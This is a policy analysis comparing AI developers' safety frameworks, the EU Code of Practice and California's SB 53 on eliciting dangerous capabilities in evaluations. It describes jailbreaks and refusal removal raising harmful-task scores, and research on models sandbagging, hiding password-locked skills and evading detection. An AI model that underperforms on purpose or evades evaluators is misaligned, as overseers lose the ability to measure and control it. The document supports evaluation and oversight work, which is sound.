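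### Amazon's "outer bounds"

Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to determine the "outer bounds" of its models' critical capabilities. This is the strongest stated aim of the seven, because Amazon seeks the limit of what a model can do, regardless of who is using it.

The clause that METR reproduces from Amazon's framework names no technique, attacker or budget. If Amazon tested a model only in a chat window and called the result its outer bound, a critic could say that the test was not maximal, but could not point to a required step that Amazon had skipped. Barnett and Thiergart also consider the goal of finding a model's outer bound out of reach. Microsoft's list of techniques is more useful to someone checking the work, even though Microsoft states a less ambitious goal.

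Amazon re-evaluates deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully enhance their capabilities. A better scaffold from an outside programmer would not trigger a new test, as is also the case under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework.

Amazon's rules on safeguards give "preventing reliable elicitation" by malicious actors as an example of adequate mitigation. Someone who gets one working answer in fifty tries has not elicited the capability reliably, but that one answer may be enough to attack a computer system.

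### G42's clause and its presumption

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, has a short clause committing it to elicitation. Its evaluations "will incorporate" techniques such as prompt engineering, fine-tuning and the use of tools by agents. These are meant to optimise performance, overcome refusals and avoid underestimating the model. Microsoft's clause does not mention overcoming refusals. G42 does not specify an attacker or a budget, so its testers decide how long to continue.

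G42 is also the only one of the seven to mention language, saying it may test models made for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. A model trained mostly on Arabic might explain a laboratory procedure well in Arabic but poorly in English, so an English test would understate its ability. Refusals can also vary by language if developers have trained a model to decline dangerous requests mainly in one. The word "may" leaves these tests optional, even for a model whose customers will rarely use English.

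Another of G42's rules can make this effort unnecessary. If a G42 model performs worse on relevant benchmarks than an outside organisation's model that has already been judged below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. The reasoning is that a weaker model cannot be more dangerous than a stronger one that testers have cleared.

For example, the outside model might score 70 percent on a biology benchmark and G42's model 65. The benchmark only approximates the dangerous task, on which the outside model might reach 40 percent with good elicitation, below a danger level of 50. The presumption is correct if G42's model also stays below 50 on that task. It would if ability on the dangerous task rose with the benchmark score in the same way for both models, but several ordinary differences between models could make this untrue.

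The two models may have different strengths that an average score doesn't show. For example, the benchmark might consist mainly of textbook questions, with a few on practical laboratory problems. If G42 had trained its model on laboratory records, the model could lose points on the textbook questions and still reach 55 percent on the dangerous task.

People may also have different access to the two models. Suppose the outside company sells its model only through a chat service and, following a rule like OpenAI's, tested it without fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. If G42 then published its own model's weights, anyone could fine-tune that model. A model that scored 38 percent on the task before fine-tuning might score 55 percent afterwards. The outside company's finding was correct for a chat service but does not cover a model that anyone can fine-tune.

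The two benchmark scores also do not always reflect equal elicitation effort. If the outside company obtained its 70 percent with long reasoning and repeated attempts, and G42 obtained its 65 percent from single short answers, G42's model may be the stronger one. If the outside company under-elicited its model and wrongly cleared it, the rule extends that error to every weaker model that G42 compares with it.

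The rule is still reasonable for a model that is far behind. If G42's model scored 30 percent in the example, and both companies had tested the same way, full expert testing would probably reveal little. The rule would be safer if it applied only to models that trailed by a wide margin, and only if G42 planned to release its model on terms no more open than those the outside company had tested for.

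### Why a refusal rate answers a different question

xAI, which makes the Grok models, set its main thresholds on how a model behaves. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) left its limits for malicious use to a later version. By the framework it last updated on 30 December, xAI (2025) had settled on two numbers. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie.

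A capability test measures whether a model can give a useful answer, while a refusal test measures whether it will. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but declines 98 percent of requests passes xAI's refusal test, while a model that knows no chemistry and replies with nonsense fails it if every reply counts as an answer. Neither result shows how much harm would follow if someone removed the refusals.

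This difference affected Meta's comparison of Muse Spark with rival models on chemical and biological capabilities. Meta left out Claude Opus 4.6 because that model refused so many of the questions. If Meta had marked each refusal as a wrong answer, one of the leading models of the time would have looked poor at biology.

A low answer rate also protects less than it appears to. If a model answers 4 percent of restricted questions, and each of an attacker's fifty rewordings had an independent 4 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one answer would be 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and the chance could be lower because a model that firmly refuses one wording will often refuse the next. But it could also be higher, because an attacker can choose wordings that are more likely to work.

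Refusal rates are useful for checking safeguards once a developer has measured capability. Meta first assesses how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, then uses refusal rates to check how well the safeguards work. Its example criteria for a high-risk model in biology include safe responses to at least 80 percent of the questions in a refusal benchmark, and to at least 40 percent when testers use typical jailbreaks.

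xAI did list capability tests as well. They included a virology exam on practical laboratory skills, a test in which the model looks for an error planted in a biological protocol, and the forty hacking challenges of Cybench. But it attached no threshold to any of them, and said only that it planned to add more. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on outside assessments which found that its models were still below a human professional at long chains of exploits, and concluded that ordinary refusals were enough. This was a below-threshold finding in all but name. xAI's framework did not specify what scaffold or how many attempts the outside testers should use, although a long chain of exploits is the kind of task on which they matter most.

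The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the 2025 thresholds are "near-meaningless" and that meeting them is little evidence of safety. It also says xAI did not strictly apply the MASK threshold to Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. xAI dismissed concerns about the model's result because it did not expect people to use it as a general assistant, but the framework made no exception for programming models. The criticism of the thresholds themselves seems right as far as capability is concerned, though a model that answers half of all restricted questions would plainly be worse than one that answers a twentieth.

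In its latest framework, effective 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) no longer gives either number in its sections on weapons and loss of control. It promises "state-of-the-art model evaluations", which may include expert attacks on the model and studies of how much it helps people. It also says its final judgement will consider how reliable the methods were, which would give a careful reviewer grounds to object to weak elicitation. xAI still does not commit its testers to removing refusals, fine-tuning the model or giving it the best available scaffold. It now accepts that frontier models with the right software around them can already give meaningful help with cyberattacks, which makes a reassuring finding in that field harder to justify.

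### Benchmarks and guardrails at the remaining four

Magic, a start-up that builds models for programming, uses benchmark scores to decide when serious testing must begin. According to METR, Magic promises to develop detailed dangerous-capability evaluations before it deploys frontier coding models, and to halt development if a model passes the benchmark thresholds before those evaluations are ready. The rule is strong once a model passes the thresholds, because Magic cannot then treat the lack of a good test as a sign of safety. But if Magic ran the benchmark with a weak set-up, a capable model could score below the thresholds, delaying the tests that would have revealed its abilities.

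Naver, a South Korean internet company, focuses on safeguards. It evaluates a system's risks, adds safeguards, and says it should deploy the system only if they have "proven effective". Testing safeguards well also takes effort and skill, because testers must try hard to get past them. But these tests measure the system with its safeguards in place, so Naver would still not know what someone who stole the model could do without them.

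Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, covers more immediate and ordinary harms, such as malware, discriminatory decisions and insecure code. Elicitation matters less for some of these. For example, to find out whether a model writes insecure code for ordinary customers, a tester should use it as customers do, because trying to elicit its best work would hide the fault. Elicitation still matters for malware, because criminals will try to get the best results they can.

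NVIDIA assigns a model to a risk category according to its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. The developer knows the intended use and can restrict autonomy, but it has to measure capabilities. If testers underrate them, NVIDIA may put the model in too low a category and fail to detect risks early, which its framework relies on doing.

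## The EU Code of Practice and the frameworks written to comply with it

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish two safety frameworks, a voluntary policy and a document that explains how the company meets its legal duties. Those duties come mainly from the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). An elicitation commitment missing from the voluntary policy may appear in the compliance document.

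The European Commission released a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to show developers how to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text. The chapter applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

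### What Appendix 3.2 requires

Developers who sign the Code promise to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. Appendix 3.2 suggests adapting test-time (inference) compute, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, and using fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The duty on sandbagging goes further than version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists countermeasures only as a "potential response".

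The words "such as" introduce the list of techniques, so testers do not have to use every one. The glossary supports this reading because it defines "including" as introducing a required minimum, and the drafters did not use that word here. A developer could leave out fine-tuning only if its elicitation was still state of the art without it. The appendix doesn't name repeated sampling. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' test reports with Appendix 3.2, counts scores based on five attempts as a use of test-time compute.

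Whichever techniques testers choose, the Code requires them to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and also to match the way others are expected to use it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's based their standard on the attacker's abilities, while Google DeepMind bases its standard on the systems likely to be built with the model. In the earlier example of the ransomware gang, a signatory would need a test set-up as good as the gang's. For accidents, the standard is the model's expected use.

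Expected use covers systems that the developer plans or is considering. It also covers systems that people already build with similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. For example, if customers run a rival's model for days at a time in a scaffold that keeps notes, a developer could not justify a one-hour test by saying that nobody had yet connected its new model to that scaffold.

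The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of such models accept as best at the time, and the "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Suppose every leading developer uses a scaffold that lets a model solve 40 percent of a set of tasks, and a university group publishes one that raises the score to 55 percent. A developer who keeps the old scaffold follows best practice but falls short of the Code. Defining the state of the art this way prevents the industry from lowering the standard by agreeing on a weak method, as long as someone can establish where the forefront lies.

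A recital allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk, which is realistic only for a model far behind the frontier.

The Code doesn't quantify the skill or money of people who might misuse a model, and leaves each developer to describe them in its own risk scenarios. It is more specific about theft, and requires developers to plan their security against several kinds of attacker, including outside groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A similar figure for misuse would have given testers a budget to match.

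### Time, staff and access

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the field. It suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD, three years of direct experience, or having designed a widely used evaluation. Teams must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a developer that allowed only five days would need a good reason.

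Developers must also provide enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Suppose a team gives a model forty tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to eight hours per attempt. The attempts could take up to 3,200 hours, or about 133 days, if run one after another. With forty copies of the model running at once, they would take at most 80 hours, so the team could read the transcripts, fix the scaffold and run everything again within the four weeks.

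The team must have engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the scores, which is close to METR's advice to look for "spurious" failures. Testers must also have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists", so the Code doesn't oblige a developer to create one. OpenAI's limit on refusals in version 2 is easier to check.

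Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, time and resources. A developer is exempt if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then count their absence as an additional source of uncertainty. It is also exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

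This second exception resembles G42's presumption that a model is safe if it scores below one that another company has cleared, but it is stricter. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, on benchmarks of both general ability and the specific risk. The developer must not know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. If another company built the reference model, the developer must also have the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. These conditions rule out many of the mistakes that G42's rule permits. One weakness is that a model on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference even if nobody tested it to the Code's standard, unless there are other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

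After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exception applies. These evaluators may find abilities that the original testers missed. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Appendix 3 applies only to the full risk assessment, which developers must complete, at a minimum, before they put a model on the market. During development they can run lighter tests that "need not adhere" to the appendix. A company could therefore use a capable model internally for months without state-of-the-art elicitation, unless the lighter tests or other evidence prompted a full assessment.

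### Safety margins, reports and retests

When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the test. In the inequality used earlier for Google DeepMind's buffer, *g* + *d* ≤ *b*, under-elicitation is *g*, later improvement is *d*, and the margin is *b*. The Code sets no size for the margin, but it mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If better scaffolds had raised the scores of a developer's last three models by 8, 12 and 15 points after their release, a margin of 5 points for its next model would be hard to defend.

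The developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain how testers elicited the model's capabilities and what access and resources they had. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. If a defect such as cut-off instructions affects 30 percent of runs, five samples have about an 83 percent chance of including it, but the chance falls to about 23 percent if the defect affects 5 percent of runs. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

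Developers have to publish only a summary of the report, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results at a high level but doesn't have to describe the elicitation.

Signatories must repeat the full assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. The Code's examples include additional tools, more inference compute and a material improvement in state-of-the-art evaluation methods. A much better scaffold from an outside programmer could therefore require new tests of a model already on sale. Amazon's framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework contain no such requirement. The Code also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies.

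### Who has signed and what force the Code has

Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, and xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, according to AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes the Commission's list. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025).

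Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must still comply with the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) says they can rely on the Code's Safety and Security chapter to meet the Act's obligations for models with systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also use other appropriate methods. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these obligations by requesting information, accessing models or recalling them.

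A signatory that uses a poor scaffold breaks its commitment under the Code, which may weaken its claim to comply with the Act. The AI Office can ask the signatory to justify why it considers its method state of the art. Meta, which did not sign the Code, has to show compliance with the Act in some other way. Its framework is more specific about elicitation than the public documents of several signatories.

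Enforcement also depends on whether the Commission has people who can recognise weak elicitation. When the Code appeared, the chairs of the chapter's drafting group praised the AI Office's technical staff but called for many more. They supported expanding the office's AI Safety unit to 100 people and wanted the Commission to recruit specialists the way UK AISI does.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

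OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code. It covers models that OpenAI has released, and some internal models for the risk that they might get around human oversight.

OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" of the threats it has identified. This wording is weaker than Appendix 3.2, because a test can contain excellent tasks and still run the model in a poor scaffold. OpenAI repeats that one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound, and says that it includes "appropriate safety margins". It sets no rules for refusals, scaffolds or fine-tuning.

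| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of effort | Approximate what the expected adversary could elicit | State-of-the-art evaluations | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches misuse actors and expected use |
| Refusals | Negligible rate on the tests | No rule | Access to the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate |
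| Scaffolds | Best presently available | No rule | Named as a means |
| Fine-tuning | Depends on expected access | No rule | Named as a means |
| Sandbagging | A "potential response" | No testing rule | Techniques must minimise the risk |
| External evaluators | When available and feasible | "May" take part | Required, with exceptions |

OpenAI's voluntary framework is stricter on elicitation than the document the company wrote for regulators. The Code is stricter than both on most points, but the voluntary framework's rule on refusals is more precise.

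OpenAI's public summary contains nothing as definite on elicitation as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for developers, though the full framework that OpenAI prepares for the AI Office may contain more. METR's draft interprets the Code as requiring a framework to describe how the company will carry out its risk assessments, and it includes a commitment to state-of-the-art elicitation techniques. One version also includes elicitation in a sample threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if, once elicited, it can solve challenges that take a median expert eight hours, with 50 percent reliability.

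OpenAI also departs from the Code on harmful manipulation. The Code lists this among four risks that every signatory must assess, with model evaluations as part of each assessment, and also calls for monitoring after release. OpenAI writes that such monitoring may address this risk better than model evaluations before deployment. Monitoring can show how people use a model in an influence campaign, which a laboratory test may not, but it can reveal the capability only after people have access to it.

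The two texts also differ on retesting. Under the Code, a developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools "have not changed". OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if capabilities "have not materially changed". OpenAI's examples of reasons to update earlier include further training, riskier uses in its own systems and serious incidents, but not better evaluation methods. These are only examples, so OpenAI could still retest a model when a better scaffold appears.

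In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, which it calls exploratory, a model reaches the middle tier partly by showing that it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Such a model could also hide its abilities in biology or hacking, which would cast doubt on any low scores there. The framework does not require testers to reconsider those scores.

### The documents from Anthropic and Google

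Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic says the framework is for complying with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The compliance framework has a tiered system for evaluating capabilities and covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

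Anthropic's compliance framework is wider in scope than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current thresholds do not include cyberattacks. Anthropic's public descriptions of the framework do not cover how testers must elicit capabilities, so they don't show that it is stricter than the policy on this point. But version 3.4 of the policy has no elicitation clause, so any definite elicitation duty in the framework would go beyond it. Appendix 3.2 of the Code certainly goes beyond the policy, and it would bind Anthropic as a signatory regardless of what the company's own documents contain.

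When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026 and removed the elicitation clause, its separate compliance framework had been in place for about two months. Removing the clause therefore did not necessarily change what the law required Anthropic to do.

Google appears to have no separate compliance framework, as METR listed only the Frontier Safety Framework for it in a December 2025 comparison. As a signatory of the Code, Google has accepted a much stronger duty on elicitation than the one-sentence promise in that framework. This may explain why its *Safety & Security Report* on Gemini 4 Argon gave much more detail on elicitation than the framework requires. The report's title nearly matches the Code's term for a Model Report, and it includes accounts of elicitation and external testing, which the Code calls for.

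### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, assess whether a model has reached them, and incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

None of this sets a standard for elicitation, and the law does not name a technique, an attacker or a budget. In the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the word "elicit" appears in the definition of a critical safety incident. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring can count as such an incident, unless the deception happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception limits which events count as incidents and does not specify how hard testers must try to find a capability.

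The law holds a developer to its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to avoid specific promises. Suppose one company promises to give a model ten attempts at every task without refusals, and another promises "appropriate" elicitation. If both allow only eight attempts, the first has broken its framework and may have broken the law. The second can argue that eight attempts were appropriate, although it tested no better. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

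It also matters which document a developer designates as its official framework. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework, which doesn't limit refusals, rather than its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which does. If OpenAI tested a model that often refused, it would fall short of the voluntary policy, but it would be harder to show that it had violated SB 53.

A violation could also go unnoticed. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. These may reveal a stolen model or a harmful release, but in most cases only someone on the testing team would know whether a low score came from a weak model or a poor scaffold.

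## The techniques compared, with one model tested under every framework

No developer's current framework requires testers to train every model on the dangerous task before concluding that it falls below a threshold. In the table, "required" means the developer presents the technique as a standard part of its tests. "Conditional" means the technique applies only in stated circumstances or as one of two alternatives. "Mentioned" means the framework gives it as an example, an option or an aim. "Absent" means the technique is missing from the provisions on testing capabilities, though it may appear elsewhere in the framework, such as in tests of safeguards.

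| Developer and text | Refusal removal | Task fine-tuning | Scaffolds | Tools | Inference compute or best-of-*n* | Expert red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Required | Conditional | Required | Mentioned | Required (top settings) | Mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent |
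| Microsoft, 2026 | Absent | Conditional | Conditional | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| Meta, April 2026 | Mentioned | Conditional | Required (agent tests) | Required (agent tests) | Required (agent tests) | Absent |
| Amazon | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| G42 | Required | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| xAI, June 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
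| Magic, Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The entries for Amazon and G42, and the last row, are based on clauses METR collected in December 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, so its row may change soon.

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a single scale for comparing techniques that work in different ways. The scale is the "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The paper's results match the five- to twentyfold gains in UK AISI's guide, and the techniques usually have a one-off cost below 1 percent of the cost of the original training run.

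These factors can't simply be multiplied together, because the techniques interact. A model that loses marks through careless arithmetic will improve if testers give it a calculator or make it check its work, but checking adds little once it has the calculator. In other cases one technique depends on another, as when a tool may be useless until a scaffold lets the model call it. Testers therefore have to try the combinations that an attacker would use.

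### Removing refusals

Removing refusals raises a model's score because the model answers questions it used to refuse. This doesn't teach it anything, so the new score reflects an ability the model already had.

The effect can be large. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 110 harmful tasks, plus variations, that require calling several tools in turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85 percent of them and scored about 14 percent. When the researchers put a standard jailbreak template around the same requests, refusals fell to about 17 percent and the score rose to about 69 percent, roughly five times what a tester would have reported from the first run alone.

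OpenAI's limit on refusals and G42's aim of overcoming them would each have ruled out the first run, but the clauses in Meta's, Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's frameworks would not have.

How testers remove refusals also matters. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then used jailbreaks to get answers. The jailbreaks worked, but some reduced the models' accuracy by as much as 92 percent. A tester could therefore meet OpenAI's limit with a jailbreak prompt and still get a misleadingly low score, because the jailbreak made the model's answers less accurate.

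A helpful-only version avoids the distortion that a long jailbreak prompt causes, although careless training can also damage a model. A simple check is to give the original and helpful-only versions the same harmless questions. If the helpful-only version does noticeably worse on undergraduate chemistry, its score on chemical weapons is probably too low. None of the frameworks requires this check.

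### Fine-tuning that adds skill

Fine-tuning a model to remove refusals requires different training data from fine-tuning it to add skill. A tester who wants to remove refusals might use a few hundred forbidden requests on any subject, each with a cooperative answer. Adding hacking skill requires solved hacking exercises, or an automatic reward each time the model breaks into a practice server.

G42's clause lists "fine-tuning" without distinguishing training that removes refusals from training on dangerous tasks. A tester there could do only the first and truthfully report having fine-tuned the model. OpenAI and Meta treat the two separately, and call for training on the dangerous task mainly when outsiders will be able to retrain the model. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models for biology and hacking before publishing them in 2025. Microsoft accepts good prompting and a scaffold instead.

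The password-locked models study of 2024 gave early evidence that a few good demonstrations are often enough to bring back a skill that researchers have hidden behind a password. Training on one hidden skill sometimes also brought back others, including skills locked with different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked too when the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers.

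*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested this under harder conditions in 2025. One team trained some models to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, and another team had to identify those models. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but further training did so consistently, in some cases with a single correct demonstration of the task.

However, the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that had not been sandbagging. The demonstration may have taught the model something new, so a jump in the score is poor evidence of sandbagging. The cause matters less for a finding that the model is below a capability threshold, because if an attacker could give the model the same demonstration, the higher score is the relevant one either way.

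### Scaffolds and tools

A scaffold raises a score mainly by letting the model recover from its mistakes. Tools add abilities the model lacks, such as doing exact calculations, looking up current information and running programs.

OpenAI and Meta make the firmest promises about scaffolds, while Google DeepMind only seeks "appropriate" ones. Microsoft has the most ambitious wording on tools, but gives it as one example of how testers might prompt and scaffold a model.

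OpenAI's elicitation clause doesn't name tools, although a scaffold would normally include some. In OpenAI's example of a biology evaluation, however, testers check whether a model can work directly with tools to order precursor materials over the internet. Google DeepMind writes that risk assessment "will necessarily involve" evaluating tool use. This treats tool use as an ability to measure, but doesn't specify which tools testers must supply.

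Two groups can get very different results on the same benchmark. On InterCode-CTF, a hacking benchmark, researchers at Google DeepMind reported 29 percent in early 2024. Later that year, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reached 95 percent. Their paper, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, attributes this to prompting, tool use and several attempts at each challenge. Palisade also used newer models, so these techniques account for only part of the gap. But its scaffold was simple enough that another company's testers could have built it.

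More elaborate scaffolds do not always help. In February 2026, METR compared its own fairly plain scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, on its suite of software tasks. Neither product did significantly better. This is reassuring for developers who use a competent basic scaffold, and it suggests that most of the gain comes from going from no scaffold to a decent one. Testers still need to try alternatives, since the result could be different for a week-long attack on a network.

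xAI's launch figures for Grok 4 in July 2025 give a fairly clean comparison of the model with and without tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it scored about 25 percent without tools and 39 percent with them. A version that ran several agents in parallel reached 44 percent. xAI used these techniques to show customers how good the model was, but its safety framework doesn't commit the company to using any of them when it tests for dangerous capabilities.

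### Inference compute

More inference compute lets a model reason for longer before it acts and take more actions before it has to stop. An attacker needs money to use it, but no special skill.

UK AISI measured how token limits affect performance in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). It tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two practice networks it had built, one of which imitates a company and takes 32 steps to compromise fully. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Each tenfold increase in the limit added about the same number of completed steps, and UK AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

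This makes it hard to know when a tester can stop. If a model completes ten steps with 10 million tokens and fourteen with 100 million, extrapolating the trend gives about eighteen with a billion. If a developer reports only the first figure, its choice of budget has determined the result. Publishing scores at two or three budgets would let readers estimate how the model would perform with a larger one.

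OpenAI's rule on top settings doesn't set a budget, because a scaffold can keep starting new sessions after the model reaches the limit of its longest reasoning mode. Meta's rule covers the budget, while Google DeepMind asks only for an "appropriate" amount.

### Repeated sampling and the best-of-*n* formula

Testers can also spend inference compute on many separate attempts. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts was

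1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To find how many attempts bring this chance to a level *A*, solve for *n* and round up:

*n* = ln(1 − *A*) / ln(1 − *p*).

If a model succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts to break into a practice network and the alarm level is 50 percent, the formula gives 13.5, so the model exceeds the alarm level at 14 attempts. With a better scaffold that raises its success rate to 12 percent, it does so at 6 attempts.

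| Attempts | Chance of success at 5% per attempt | Chance of success at 12% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 23% | 47% |
| 6 | 26% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 72% |
| 14 | 51% | 83% |
| 20 | 64% | 92% |

Each attempt with the better scaffold is worth about two and a half attempts without it. An attacker can therefore make up for a weaker scaffold by paying for more attempts, and testers who measure only the effect of the scaffold or only the effect of more attempts will underestimate the danger.

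The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. It can be badly wrong when *p* is an average over different tasks. Suppose a model always solves one exercise in twenty and never solves the other nineteen. Its average is 5 percent, and it will still be 5 percent after a thousand attempts. In a milder case, the model has a 10 percent chance on half of the exercises and none on the rest. After 14 attempts it will have solved about 39 percent of them, compared with the 51 percent the formula predicts, and it can never solve more than half.

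In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an open model solved 15.9 percent of the problems on a software-repair benchmark with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. That is a large gain for a technique that needs no expertise. But if every problem had the same 15.9 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, the formula would predict more than 90 percent solved after 14 attempts and almost 100 percent after 250. Because the chance differs between problems, testers should apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results.

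More attempts also help less if the attacker can't reliably recognise a success, like the novice with twenty laboratory protocols. Suppose his check accepts every correct protocol and one in ten wrong ones. If 5 percent of the model's protocols are correct, then of every 1,000, the check accepts 50 correct ones and 95 wrong ones. The first protocol it accepts has only about a 34 percent chance of being correct, and more attempts alone would never raise that chance to an alarm level of 50 percent. A better scaffold that raised the model's success rate to 12 percent would raise the chance to 58 percent.

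Failed attempts may also make later ones harder, since a company that notices three clumsy intrusions may block the fourth. The formula therefore works better for an attack that the hacker can rehearse offline, such as finding a flaw in software he has downloaded.

Testers also have to estimate *p*, which takes more than a handful of runs. If the true rate is 5 percent, they need 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Putting an estimated rate into the formula gives a result that is slightly too low on average. With two successes in 40 runs, the formula gives a 51 percent chance of at least one success in 14 attempts. The standard unbiased method calculates how often 14 runs drawn at random from those 40 would include a success, and gives 58 percent.

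None of the current frameworks lists repeated sampling among its elicitation techniques. Meta's comes closest. Its example pass marks for hacking count a success within ten attempts, so testers must make ten attempts or estimate the result. In the 2024 review of its own shortcomings, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), Anthropic called best-of-*n* a "basic" technique, but its current policy doesn't ask for it.

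### Expert best-of-*n*

Some tasks are so long that a tester could run thousands of attempts without seeing a model complete one unaided. For such tasks, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes a method in which the model suggests several next actions at each step, an expert picks the most promising, and the run continues from there. As long as the expert only chooses, every action in the finished run is one that the model suggested.

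The method also estimates how likely the model was to succeed alone. If the expert picks one of ten suggestions at a difficult step, the method assumes that the model had a one-in-ten chance of taking it. Three such steps give a probability of one in a thousand, which means the expert supplied about ten bits of information, equivalent to ten yes-or-no answers. An expert attacker could supply that help, so the completed run may be more informative than the small probability.

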